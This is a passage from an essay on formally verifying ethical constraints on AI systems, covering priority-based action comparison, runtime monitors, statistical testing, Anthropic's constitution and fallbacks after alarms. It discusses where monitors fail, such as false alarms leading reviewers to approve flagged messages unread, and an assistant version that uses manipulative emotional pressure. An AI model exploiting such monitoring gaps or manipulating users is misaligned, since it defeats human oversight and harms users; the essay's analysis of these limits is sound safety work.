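Drechsler and Plump want the program to report undecided cases because an arbitrary tie-break would give a false impression of ethical certainty. Another part of the system can then ask a person, apply an ordinary criterion such as cost, or add a property that separates the two actions. During training, these cases would show where the existing properties fail to distinguish between actions.

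The program reports fewer choices as undecided than one might expect. Each property in the published table has its own priority, so two actions are undecided only if they violate exactly the same properties. In the earlier example, the aircraft can land on the ruined chapel or on the rare bird's nesting ground. If protecting animals has a higher priority than protecting buildings, the program chooses the chapel and does not report the choice as undecided, even if nobody ever considered that comparison.

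The designers could give both properties the same priority. Each landing would then violate one property at that level, and the program would correctly report the case as undecided. But it would also report a choice between destroying the whole chapel and damaging one wall as undecided, because a property is either violated or not, regardless of the amount of damage. The report therefore wouldn't distinguish plans that are incomparable from plans where one is plainly better.

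### Who classifies the situation?

The program compares lists of violations that something else has to produce. Drechsler and Plump illustrate this with an assistant that recommends a course of action to a user. One version applies misleading emotional pressure, and the other presents the facts and leaves the decision to the user. The program selects the second because the first violates both autonomy and the ban on manipulation. But it does this only if a person or another program has classified the emotional message as manipulative. Otherwise, the program may make a formally correct comparison and still choose the wrong version.

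ETHAN depended on its planner in the same way, but judging whether there are people in a field is much easier than judging whether a message is manipulative. A language model is an obvious candidate for the second task. Suppose it catches 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If an agent writes 10,000 messages, of which 20 are manipulative, the model will catch 19 and miss one. It will also flag about 100 harmless messages, so more than four in five of its alarms will be false. If people have to review every flagged message, they may start approving them without reading them.

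The formal part of such a check is fast. Even for the Mars rover, the monitor that Ferrando and colleagues built took 0.68 milliseconds per event on average. Reading a message and deciding which properties it violates is likely to take far longer, and a proof about the comparison does not cover this step.

Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They recommend specifying what surrounds the model, such as its tool calls and use of memory, and combining the resulting guarantees with statistical evidence about the model. A language model could also help write the properties to be checked by translating policy documents into formal candidates for human experts to approve. Their own examples are written by hand and involve no language model.

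Requirements about sequences of actions are more promising, because a program can often check them without interpreting any text. One of the paper's properties is that a dangerous action never happens unless a person has authorized it. A monitor can test this exactly if the tools themselves record authorizations. These requirements still need careful wording. Another property is supposed to require assistance soon after the agent detects a threat to life, but the printed formula uses an operator that, in the standard language, requires assistance at *every* step of the time window, when one step would presumably be enough.

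### Reasons instead of rules

Anthropic took a different approach in January 2026, when it published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude language models. Unlike an earlier version, which listed separate principles, the new document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases.

Explanations may help in situations that nobody listed in advance. A rule about evacuation roads is useful only if somebody wrote it before the flood. A model that has learned why one shouldn't obstruct people in danger might avoid the road without such a rule, as a sensible pilot would. This is close to what particularists say about moral judgement, and it addresses the weakness that ETHAN, JUNO and SLEEC share.

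The drawback is that there is no longer a property to check, because "Respect people's autonomy, for these reasons" does not specify which sentences violate it. *Formal Raising* makes a related point about Constitutional AI, the earlier training method in which a language model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles. The principles are explicit, but they mainly serve to produce training signals. Such training can make a behaviour very unlikely without ruling it out, whereas a formal invariant excludes it from every run of the formal model.

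Evidence about such a system has to come mostly from its behaviour. Developers can test it on many situations and have people judge the results. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 test conversations. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't cover contexts that the developers didn't foresee.

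Statistics of this kind can't show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. Fisher and colleagues give a typical aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, an aircraft would need to fly about three billion hours without a catastrophe. For a writing assistant, a much higher failure rate may be tolerable, and its developers may learn more from a few thousand well-chosen tests than from a proof about a list of labels.

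Proofs and tests can cover different parts of one system. A firm rule such as "never delete records without authorization" can be enforced by a check on the tool that deletes records, and a proof can show that no instruction to the model can bypass it. Tests and human judgement would still be needed to assess whether the model gives considerate advice.

### After the alarm

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that the proof no longer applies, but not what the system should do next. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, switching to a failsafe system, or reassessing whether the system is still safe. Each option needs its own ethical justification.

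In the cruise control example, the team changed the original program because people widely consider it important that a car should not override its driver. The new version's proof holds only as long as the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions. If the monitor detects that the driver has done so, the car could switch back to the original program, which has a valid proof, but it would then override the driver. Verification cannot settle whether the driver's authority or the guarantee matters more in that situation.

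JUNO does nothing when no action is permissible, but doing nothing can also be unsafe. Farrell and colleagues say a system has *passive safety* if it stays safe when it takes no action. A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle usually has passive safety, but an aircraft low on fuel does not. A care robot may lose it within a second, when the person beside it falls. Fisher and colleagues therefore require a system's safety model to consider the effects of inaction as well as those of its actions.

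Some fallbacks are more active. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. This is better than hovering until the battery runs out, but it assumes the path behind the drone is still clear. Handing over to a person assumes someone is available and can understand the situation in time. The systems Farrell and colleagues compare differ widely in how quickly a person would have to take over.

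The objection is therefore correct, but it is a stronger reason to design the fallback carefully than to reject monitors. Without the monitor, the car would continue under a proof that no longer applied, and nobody would know. Designers can choose a fallback for each declared context and check it in an environment model with as few assumptions as possible, since the fallback will run only when some assumption has already failed.

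Designers of a language-model agent could include "pause" and "ask a person" among the actions that a program like Drechsler and Plump's compares. If a user describes chest pains, pausing would then count as a failure to assist in an emergency, and the program would rank it below giving the user the number for an ambulance. This works if the agent has correctly classified the message as an emergency. If the alarm went off because the agent's classifications had become unreliable, its assessment of pausing is no more reliable than its other assessments.
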